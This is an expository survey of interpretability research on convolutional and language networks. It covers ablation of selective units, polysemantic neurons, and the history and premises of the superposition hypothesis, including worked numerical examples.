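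They then compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it, measured as the increase in the network's error score (its loss) on test images. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to damage. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. Early layers produced nearly all of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective filters also did no more damage than removing others.

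The researchers' employer, DeepMind (2018), summarised the result by saying that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons whose activity is hard to interpret. This claim goes further than the experiment supports, because a unit can be easy to interpret and still have low selectivity. Suppose a CIFAR-10 unit detects fur perfectly, responding equally to cats, deer, dogs and horses and to nothing else. Its μ_max is 1 and its μ_rest is 3/9, so its selectivity is 0.5, whereas a perfect cat detector scores 1. The fur detector is just as easy to interpret, and it provides about 0.97 bits of information about the class, compared with 0.47 for the cat detector.

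Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur, and that their results might not extend to feature-selective directions. They also repeated the comparison using the information each unit carries about the class, a measure that would favour the fur detector, and got similar results. The finding therefore depends less on the choice of formula, but it still concerns information about classes.

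The score can also be high for a poor detector, because it uses only averages. A unit that responds to only 5% of Monarch butterflies and to nothing else scores 1, the maximum. Gale and colleagues found that this measure overestimated how selective AlexNet's units were.

Combining units from different layers can also distort the correlation. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them causes 5 and 6 points of damage, respectively. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them causes 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but across all four units the relationship looks negative. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, in fully connected networks. When they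 removed units from one layer at a time, removing those with more class information or higher selectivity generally did more damage, at least in networks with ReLU.

This can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues still found the negative relationship in early layers when they looked at layers separately. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found much the same in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Removing the most selective filters first did less damage than removing filters at random in the network's early and middle parts, but more damage in its last part.

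### Damage to individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the damage to each class separately. Their main example is a bed-detecting unit in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15.

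Every class had the same number of test photographs, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. Removing a unit that matters for only a few scenes therefore barely changes it. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even a complete failure to recognise youth hostels would lower it by at most 0.27 points.

The bed unit was one of many whose removal hurt particular classes. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

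The largest drop among 365 classes would be well above zero even if all the changes were noise, so the 10-point drop should be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose removing a unit changed whether the network was right on 5% of photographs, helping as often as it hurt. With 200 test photographs per class, the change in each class would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the worst-hit class would typically lose between 4 and 5 points. A 10-point drop is clearly larger than that, but chance could account for a good part of the smaller drops.

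Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. Selectivity was a much better predictor of the drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class, which was larger when the removed unit was more selective.

They also checked whether the labels from Network Dissection, the IoU method, reflect what a unit does for the network. They trained a simple classifier on the IoU scores of units in three AlexNets, then used it to predict which class would be hurt most by removing each unit in two others. It was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a uniform guess among 365 scenes. This is good evidence that the labels often describe something the network uses.

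Removing a unit sometimes improves recognition of a class. Zhou and colleagues saw small gains in classes with no apparent connection to the removed unit. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of an audio model, reports that removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop. These neurons may have been leading the model to mislabel some country and pop recordings.

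### Removing a random direction instead

The rotation test showed that units are easier to match with named concepts than random directions are. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of rotation to test whether the network also depends on units more. They rotated the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and then undid the rotation. If a is the activation at some position and u is a direction of length 1, this replaces a with

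a − (a · u)u

so the activation no longer has any component along u. When u is a unit's axis, this is ordinary ablation.

In both AlexNet's conv5 and a late layer of a ResNet, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. It also did slightly more damage overall, but the gap was visible only when the graph's scale was magnified.

The comparison is fair in one respect, since each ablation removes 1/256 of the squared activation when averaged over all 256 directions, whether the directions are units or rotated axes. But a bed unit activates mostly on photographs with beds, so removing it takes a lot of activation from those photographs and little from the rest, while removing a random direction takes a little from nearly every photograph.

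The control shows that units are special in how the network computes, as well as in how people interpret it. But random directions are as weak a comparison here as they were in the rotation test. Removing a direction at angle θ to a concept's direction reduces the concept's strength by a fraction cos²θ. In the earlier example of concepts spread equally over four units, removing one of the four takes away a quarter of the concept and removing a random direction takes away about 0.4%, so removing units would again do far more damage. A stronger test would compare ablating units with ablating learned concept vectors.

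### Batch normalization and dropout

How much a class depends on one unit also varies with the training method. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to AlexNet's convolutional layers, which left accuracy about the same but reduced the damage to the worst-hit class. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization made networks more robust to ablation and made their filters less selective. But those filters carried more information about the class, which suggests that each was informative about several classes instead of one.

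Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which keeps the network from depending on any one unit. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of conv5's units at each training step, removing a single unit after training did far less damage to any class. The layer also had many fewer interpretable units, as measured by Network Dissection, and accuracy was 2% lower. In conv4, where they hadn't applied dropout, single units became more important.

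They concluded that dropout scatters class information across the units. It could also lead the network to keep several copies of the same information. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network can become robust to dropout by making just enough copies to withstand the fraction of units dropped in training. Their results fit this explanation, since networks that had memorised labels stayed robust until the fraction of ablated units exceeded the fraction dropped in training, and then lost accuracy quickly. Networks trained on true labels stayed robust well beyond that point.

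### Removing several units

A network that can still recognize a class after losing any one unit may depend on a small group of units to do so. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing the first five lowered that accuracy by about 28 points and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. They appear to have chosen the units using the same photographs they used to measure the damage, which would exaggerate these figures somewhat.

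Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on the training photographs and measuring the damage on others. They used VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained on the same 365 scenes. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each class, they tested how well the network could tell that class from all the others, with guessing at 50%:

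| Units removed | "Ski resort" accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes behaved similarly. Removing a class's top 20 units left accuracy at 53.0% on average, close to chance, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

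About 4% of the layer's units account for most of the network's ability to tell one scene from the rest. This is far from both a grandmother cell, where a single unit represents the scene, and a code in which every unit matters to every class. The network seems to work by composition, recognising a ski resort from the things it contains.

The groups overlap, though. With 20 units for each of 365 classes, the average unit belongs to about 14 groups. Losing "ski resort" completely could account for at most 0.27 points of the 0.7-point drop in overall accuracy, so more than half of the drop came from other classes. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched named concepts better than units important to one class or none. This makes sense if the concepts are objects such as trees, which appear in many scenes, and it is another reason not to treat class selectivity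 as a measure of interpretability.

A related experiment used a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the tree area in the pictures by 53.3%, and plausible walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. These units help to draw trees, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must help too.

More recent work selects units by how much they contribute to the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced a network's accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Eliminating a class took fewer channels when they were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation.

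### Pairs of units and redundancy

Removing units in pairs can reveal dependence that single ablations miss. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed pairs of units from an MNIST network with only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The network classified 94.6% of digits correctly.

Removing the most important of the 20 units lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, mostly because the network stopped recognising 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing another unit, which mattered almost entirely for the digit 1, lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, so the unit that was easier to interpret was less important. Four units barely mattered. The contrast with AlexNet, a much larger network, suggests that network size strongly affects how much any one unit matters.

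Removing two units together often did more damage than the two single removals added together. In one case, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s only when both units were missing. Meyes and colleagues took this as a sign of redundancy, meaning that each unit could compensate for the loss of the other.

Two units can represent different things and still do more damage when removed together than when removed separately. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 3 points, and two units each add 2 points to its score. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays right. Removing both leaves a deficit of 1, so the answer is wrong. This would happen whether both units detected the same stroke or one detected a loop and the other a vertical line. The extra damage shows only that the network can answer correctly as long as it has one of the two units.

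Amjad and colleagues found stronger signs of redundancy in a fully connected CIFAR-10 network. In one layer, about 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 units to destroy the network's ability to classify. Other units could therefore support some classification after those 100 were gone.

Networks can also recover with more training. Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed filters from one of the most important layers of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, and retrained the layers after it. Even with about 80% of the filters gone, the network came within 4 points of its original accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct class was among its top five guesses). The remaining filters therefore held most of the necessary information, but the original network couldn't use them to make up for the loss without retraining.

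### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a unit it learned to work with. It can't show whether the network needed to develop such units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them.

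On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, discouraging selectivity with an α of −1 reduced a ResNet's mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Discouraging it more strongly lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as in a network trained without this term. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet could lose nearly all of its selectivity with a drop of about two points in accuracy. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at the highest, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

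A network could satisfy this objective by rotating its selective directions away from the units, so that combinations of units favoured one class even though no single unit did. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. That maximum also fell as the pressure increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, then, the networks hadn't just moved their selectivity into other directions. But because the search maximised an average over all the directions in a layer, it could have missed a few highly selective ones.

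These results show that a network can classify well without units that strongly favour one class, but some ordinary networks may still use such units, as the bed unit suggests. The results also don't settle whether networks need units that detect features, because a network made entirely of fur, wheel and sky detectors could have low class selectivity.

If selective units are unnecessary, it's puzzling that training produces them. Ranadive and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers of a ResNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and fell over the next few. Suppressing it from the start harmed the finished network, but suppressing it after the first pass made little difference. They suggest that selective units give the network a crude shortcut at the beginning of training, and that those found in these layers later in training are mostly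 left over from that stage.

### What small damage can mean

If removing a unit barely changes a network's accuracy, the unit may be useless, it may matter to only a few classes, it may have close copies elsewhere in the layer, or it may carry a small part of a code distributed over many units. Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals losses that are hard to see in the average, but it is harder to tell copies from a distributed code.

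Suppose ten units each add 1 to the "dog" score whenever a dog is present, and the next-highest class scores 6.5. Removing any three units leaves the answer unchanged, but removing a fourth makes it wrong. The ten units might all be copies of one dog detector, or they might detect ten different things, such as fur, snouts and tails, so that only their sum represents "dog". If no other class uses these units, removing any combination of them gives the same results in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, we'd have to look at photographs on which the units disagree, such as a dog seen from behind, with a tail but no visible snout.

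The rest of the network can also compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer from a language model caused another layer to increase its effect and make up for part of the damage. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation across several families of language models, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another. If image networks do this too, the damage from removing a unit will understate what the unit contributes to the intact network.

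Large damage is also ambiguous. A unit that always outputs 5 carries no information about the image, but clamping it to zero shifts the next layer's inputs and could ruin the answer. A unit can also be essential without meaning anything alone. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units where the class is A if exactly one of them is on and B otherwise. If each unit is on equally often for both classes, its class selectivity is zero and its activity alone gives no information about the class, even though the network needs both units.

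Replacing a unit's activation with its value from another image is more informative than removing the unit. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, did this in a network that reconstructs radar images with speckle, a grainy noise. They ran the network on clean and noisy versions of the same scene and copied selected activations from the clean run into the noisy one. Restoring the 36 neurons that responded most selectively to speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse. Restoring a different set of 64 neurons recovered 44.1% of the lost quality, and 96.5% of that gain remained when they held the 36 selective neurons at their noisy values. Using activations of matched size from a different scene made the reconstruction worse, so the 64 neurons carried information about the particular scene.

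## From units with mixed meanings to the idea of superposition, 2016 to 2020

Most of the tests so far measured how well a unit or direction matches one concept. But some units respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and a score for only the best-matching concept doesn't show this. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers described such units in image networks and proposed an explanation they called superposition. Researchers studying word vectors had already reached a similar idea.

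### Several views of one thing

When a program constructs a single image to activate a unit as strongly as possible, the image may jumble together everything the unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, constructed a separate image for each kind of input instead:

1. Collect photographs that activate the unit. For a unit in the final layer, they used the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class. For earlier units, they used the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most.
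2. Group the photographs into clusters, using the network's own activations to judge which ones are alike.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and start constructing an image from that average.

In a network with nearly the same design as AlexNet, visualisations of the final-layer unit for "grocery store" showed rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen and his co-authors called these the unit's facets. Units in the first two convolutional layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed more and more, first in rotation and colour and later in what they showed.

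The researchers chose how many clusters to make (ten for the final-layer units), so the number of facets isn't a finding. Final-layer units also have to be multifaceted. For example, ImageNet puts shopfronts and rows of fruit under one label, so a unit trained to detect that label must respond to both.

These facets are varied views of one thing. Nguyen and his co-authors also mention a unit from earlier work that responded to both human and lion faces, but the word "face" covers both. It is harder to find one word for what a unit responds to when it responds to cats and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call any unit that responds to several different cases "multifaceted" and keep "polysemantic" for units whose cases are unrelated.

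Their example of a multifaceted unit that isn't polysemantic is a dog-head detector in GoogLeNet. Separate units first detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and later units respond to both. This helps the network recognise dogs, since the direction a dog faces doesn't affect its breed. It's hard to see how a unit for "cat or car" would help the network name anything, unless other units showed which of the two was present.

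### The cat, fox and car unit

The best-known polysemantic unit is number 55 in a GoogLeNet layer called mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* described it in 2017, after constructing several images for the unit at once with a penalty for similarity between them. For another unit, this technique had produced a coherent set of images showing various kinds of ball, but for unit 55 it produced cats, foxes and cars. The penalty can add irrelevant details such as eyes, so the article's photographs that activate the unit are an important check.

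Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that units may not be the right pieces to study, and turned to directions. But they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful ones, and didn't know "whether there even exist particularly meaningful directions".

A researcher can go through all of a layer's units, but the layer has infinitely many directions. Picking directions at random gives no reason to prefer one over another. Learning them from labelled examples, as Net2Vec and TCAV did, finds only concepts that someone thought to label. Olah and colleagues later described units that nobody had expected, which respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other, and probably help detect the edges of objects against a blurred background. A list of labels like Broden's would probably have missed them. Dictionary learning, which was later applied to this problem, needs no labels.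 It chooses directions so that each activation is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them.

### A car feature in dog units

*Zoom In* proposed a reason for units like number 55. The team, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours studying units, mostly in GoogLeNet, and the weights that connect them. They thought most units were understandable, but polysemantic units, which have several meanings, were a major obstacle. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

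They described unit 55 slightly differently from the 2017 article, as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Foxes, which the 2017 article listed, resemble cats, so both descriptions give the unit two unrelated meanings, cats and cars. They ruled out a subtle feature common to both because the constructed images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They judged this by eye, but the conclusion is plausible.

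Olah and colleagues found evidence about the cause in a different part of the network. In layer mixed4c, one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, and no unit detects only cars. They called this arrangement superposition.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) argues that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs one layer before it mixed them. The paper proposes that sharing units in this way frees others for more important tasks. The network can still tell cars and dogs apart later, as long as they rarely appear in the same photograph.

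A small invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that in a layer with two units, long-snouted dogs give the activation (1, 0), short-snouted dogs give (0, 1) and cars give (1, 1). A unit in the next layer that computes

ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1)

outputs 1 for a car and 0 for either kind of dog. But a photograph with both kinds of dog also gives (1, 1), and the network can't distinguish it from a photograph of a car. The layer stores three concepts in two units, at the cost of errors when certain concepts appear together. Coarse coding, described in 1986, has a similar limitation, since it fails when too many dots are present at once.

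Now suppose the layer has three units and represents long-snouted dogs as (1, 1, 0), short-snouted dogs as (0, 1, 1) and cars as (1, 0, 1). Cars still share both of their units with dogs, but the weighted sum (u₁ − u₂ + u₃)/2 now gives the strength of the car exactly, whatever else is in the photograph. The layer has as many units as concepts, so sharing units does not reduce the number it needs.

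The car circuit fits both arrangements. It is good evidence that representing a concept can take several units and that one unit can help represent several concepts, at least in this part of GoogLeNet. It isn't evidence that the layer represents more concepts than it has units, because Olah and colleagues didn't count the concepts. They believed the network does this because it saves units, but their essay called its main claims speculative.

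The meaning of "superposition" has since narrowed. *Zoom In* uses the word for spreading a feature over units that also do other things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses it in the sense defined earlier, for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. The three-unit example isn't superposition by that definition.

### How many units mix unrelated concepts

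A few striking examples don't show how common such units are. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained to recognise scenes. They used the IoU score from Network Dissection but compared each unit with logical formulas instead of single labels. A formula joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A program started with single concepts and added one concept at a time, keeping the ten best formulas at each step.

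For example, Network Dissection would label one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and described sports fields in general, except football fields. Over all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten. An increase is unsurprising because the program could keep a shorter formula whenever a longer one was no better. Random directions would presumably also score higher with longer formulas.

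The formulas were more useful as a way to sort units. Mu and Andreas examined a random sample of 128 units by hand:

| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | Towers |
| A common visual pattern, though the names are unrelated | 28 | "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which all have vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | Water that isn't blue |
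| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | |

So 31% of the sampled units were polysemantic, with a margin of error of about eight points.

The second group shows how easy it is to get this number wrong. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so a unit that detects them looks polysemantic until someone notices what the pictures have in common. Some of the 40 units may also have a single meaning that nobody recognised. But the IoU score uses only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, so it would miss any weaker responses to other things. These errors would shift the number in opposite directions, and we can't tell which is larger.

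Even an exact count wouldn't test superposition, because units can serve several concepts even when the layer holds no more concepts than it has units, as in the three-unit example.

### Word senses as sums of directions

The word "superposition" had already appeared in research on language. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens when a word with several meanings has only one vector. "Tie" can mean an item of clothing, a drawn match or the act of tying. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had:

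v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" (2016) reported that a word's senses lie in "linear superposition" within its vector, meaning that the vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for each sense. Under a simplified model of how text is produced, it proved that each weight equals the share of the word's uses that have that sense. If 60% of a word's uses had one sense and 40% had another, its vector would be 0.6 times the first sense's vector plus 0.4 times the second's.

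To test this, they created artificial words with two meanings by replacing every occurrence of either word in a pair of ordinary words with a single new token. They then compared the vector learned for each token with the vector they had predicted. With the embedding method GloVe, the average cosine similarity between the learned and predicted vectors was 0.91 when they merged 1,000 pairs and 0.77 when they merged 30,000.

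Knowing that a vector is a sum doesn't reveal its parts, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues got around this by splitting up all the words at once. They looked for m directions A₁ to Aₘ such that each word's vector is close to a sum of at most k of them:

v(w) ≈ αw,₁A₁ + αw,₂A₂ + … + αw,ₘAₘ, with at most k non-zero weights

The procedure chooses the directions and weights that minimise the total squared error over all words. There are far fewer directions than words, so most directions have to help represent several words. The direction for the clothing sense of "tie" should also help represent "shoe" and "jacket", which gives it an identifiable meaning. Arora and colleagues found about 2,000 of these directions and called them atoms of discourse.

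Arora and colleagues used an existing procedure called sparse coding, which they credited to 1997 work by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Olshausen and Field had proposed it as a possible strategy of the brain's primary visual cortex. Neuroscientists usually think of the brain's cells as producing a sparse code for what the eye sees. Arora and colleagues instead started with vectors that were not sparse and used the same mathematics to look for a sparse code underlying them.

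Word vectors typically have a few hundred dimensions, so the 2,000 atoms outnumber the dimensions and can't all be at right angles. This makes them closer to the later definition of superposition than the car circuit is. But the mixing has a different cause. A word has only one vector, so training has to blend its senses, and the vector for "tie" includes the clothing sense even in a report on a football match. An image network computes new activations for each photograph, and GoogLeNet had a separate car unit before it mixed cars with dogs. Word vectors also have no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with a unit.

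In 2016, Gabriel Goh extended the method from words to images in *Decoding The Thought Vector*. He applied dictionary learning, another name for sparse coding, to a network that compresses photographs of faces into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds them. He could reconstruct most of the faces fairly well by adding together a few learned directions. He did the same for a network that captions images, according to *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), which extended the approach to vectors for whole sentences.

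Goh later co-wrote *Zoom In*, but the essay doesn't cite his or Arora and colleagues' work on dictionary learning. It suggests two possible remedies for polysemantic units: "unfolding" a network into one with purer features, or training networks not to form such units.

### What the 2022 paper cites

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which demonstrated superposition in very small networks, is the usual reference for the idea. Its first version, from September 2022, cites several of the studies of image networks described so far:

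| Work | What the paper cites it for |
|---|---|
| Bolei Zhou and colleagues on object detectors, and Network Dissection | Units that people can interpret |
| Bau and colleagues (2020) | Interpretable units in networks that generate images |
| Morcos and colleagues | Scepticism about interpretable units |
| *Feature Visualization* | Polysemantic units |
| Olah and colleagues | The superposition hypothesis, and similar units in different networks |

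This version cites Olshausen and Field and describes the search for feature directions as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. It doesn't cite the studies that most directly examined combinations of units: the 2013 comparison with random directions by Szegedy and colleagues, the filter counts by Agrawal and colleagues, Net2Vec and TCAV. It also leaves out Nguyen and colleagues, Mu and Andreas, and Arora and colleagues.

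Elhage and colleagues later revised their account of this history. In the current version, they describe the work of Arora and colleagues as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of, and say that Goh extended the idea to other kinds of vectors. They present the research on polysemantic units as a parallel line of work that led to *Zoom In*, and thank two readers for pointing out related work they had "originally missed".

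### Disagreement over credit

A history that follows the experiments rather than the word "superposition" could start in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether single units are the right things to interpret. It would continue with Nguyen and his co-authors, *Zoom In*, and Mu and Andreas. This history gives the vision studies more credit than the 2022 paper did, but its first two steps are only loosely related to mixed meanings. Szegedy and colleagues argued that units are no easier to interpret than other directions, which could be true even if no unit had two unrelated meanings. Most of the facets that Nguyen and his co-authors described are related to one another.

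Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has complained more broadly that safety researchers gave new names to existing ideas. The older idea here is most likely disentanglement, a field that tries to train networks whose units each represent one factor, such as an object's orientation or the lighting. Olah and colleagues had already called the task of resolving polysemantic units "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations".

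In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues described superposition as closely related to compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) and distributed codes, and did not present it as a new idea. They also pointed out that disentanglement research often assumes that a few important factors explain the data, whereas superposition involves many rare ones.

That difference affects which methods can work. If a layer with 256 units held 20 factors in directions at right angles to each other, rotating the axes could give each factor its own coordinate. If it held 2,000 factors, no rotation could do this, because the layer would still have only 256 coordinates. The complaint is therefore stronger for polysemantic units than for superposition in the later sense, though Arora and colleagues had already described something very close to superposition for word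 vectors.

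## The superposition argument, step by step

A layer with 256 units can't give 2,000 features a coordinate each, but it may still be able to store them. The argument that networks do this has five premises:

1. Features are directions in activation space.
2. There are more useful features than units.
3. A space with many dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions.
4. Only a few features are present at any one time.
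5. A nonlinear step such as ReLU can remove the small errors that overlapping directions cause.

A "feature" here is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A large space provably has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, but it's much harder to show that a real network has more features than units.

### Features as directions

If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the layer's activation is a weighted sum:

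h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. A unit matches its input against a template of weights, so its activation measures how strongly that pattern is present. The next layer can read a direction with a single weighted sum, whereas it might take several layers to extract a feature stored in another form. What later layers learn about one direction also carries over to new combinations of features.

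*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from images. The researchers generated pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and ran them through a vision transformer. Adding the activations for the first two pictures gave approximately the activation for the third. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the pixels themselves showed no such effect. The formula also requires each object's contribution to stay the same when the other object appears. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured the match by the angle between the vectors, which would be the same if both contributions halved.

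### More features than units

Fong and Vedaldi argued that a layer must represent at least some concepts by combinations of filters, because it usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts a network may need for a complex scene. Their own experiment had 1,189 concepts and only 256 filters in AlexNet's conv5, or more than four concepts per filter.

The conclusion is right if every concept needs its own detector, but it doesn't establish superposition. A layer with a unit for "red" and a unit for "square" can represent a red square by activating both, so it needs no third unit, and each unit still has one meaning.

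A network could recognise many of the concepts on Broden's list from other concepts. Scenes make up 460 of the 1,189, and a network can recognise many scenes from the objects in them, as Bau and colleagues found for ski resorts. Without the scenes there are still 729 concepts for 256 filters, but some of those are objects that a network could recognise from their parts. The argument also depends on the layer. AlexNet's fc7 has 4,096 units, which is enough for each concept on the list to have its own.

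A layer can have a direction that detects each concept without storing each concept as a separate feature. Suppose a layer has 16 units, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Adding up the four red units detects "red", and adding up the four square units detects "square". Doing this for every colour and shape adds eight concepts, so the layer has 24 detectable concepts, each with its own direction, but stores only 16 features. Learning a concept vector for each of 1,189 labels therefore doesn't show that a layer holds 1,189 separate features.

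Elhage and colleagues make a stronger case by pointing to features that can't easily be built from a short list of others. A sufficiently general vision network might benefit from representing every species of plant and animal and every kind of manufactured object. Language models store information about probably more people than they have neurons, including fairly obscure ones. This argument is plausible, but a particular network may not have learned all the features that would be useful to a general one, and AlexNet, for example, only had to name 1,000 classes.

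There is also no agreed way to count features. As a working definition, Elhage and colleagues prefer to call a feature a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own unit. Curve detectors meet this definition because researchers have found them in many networks. If a feature has only appeared mixed with others, someone would have to train a larger network to check whether it qualifies, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is unhelpful in such cases.

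### Composition and superposition

The red square is an example of composition, in which a network represents a thing by its separate properties. Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, argued that people use "distributed representation" both for this and for superposition, although the two have different advantages. He used examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe had published in 1989, in which units that are either on or off represent 16 coloured shapes:

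| Code | Units needed | What a red square activates |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | The unit for red squares |
| Compositional | 8 | The unit for red and the unit for squares |
| Dense | 4 | Its own pattern, such as on-on-off-off |

The local code needs twice as many units as the compositional code, but it can represent any set of objects at once, and a later unit can pick out any subset, such as black circles and white triangles but not white circles. The compositional code lets the network apply what it has learned about red things to a new red shape. But a red square with a blue circle activates the same four units as a blue square with a red circle.

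The dense code is an extreme form of superposition. It can represent 16 objects with only four units, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and the objects needn't have anything in common. But it can represent only one object at a time. If one object has the pattern 1100 and another has 0110, showing both gives 1110, which is the pattern of a third. A weighted sum of the units also can't generally pick out all the red objects, since their patterns may have nothing in common.

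Olah describes composition and superposition as competing uses of the same patterns. A set of m on-off units has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature occurs at a time, m units can represent up to 2ᵐ features.

Most real cases would lie in between. If at most three of 1,000 features can occur at once, there are about 167 million possible combinations. In principle, 28 on-off units can tell these apart, because they have 268 million patterns. If the features could occur in any combination, the layer would need 1,000 units. This calculation ignores whether a network could read such a compressed code, which depends on the geometry.

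### Fitting many directions into a layer

A space with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 directions that are all at right angles to each other. If the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

For example, 1,189 random directions in 256 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.06 with each other, and even the closest pair has a cosine of only about 0.3, an angle of 73 degrees. A careful arrangement could do better, but not perfectly. A formula known as the Welch bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap between n directions in d dimensions:

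√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 1,189 directions in 256 dimensions, this is about 0.055.

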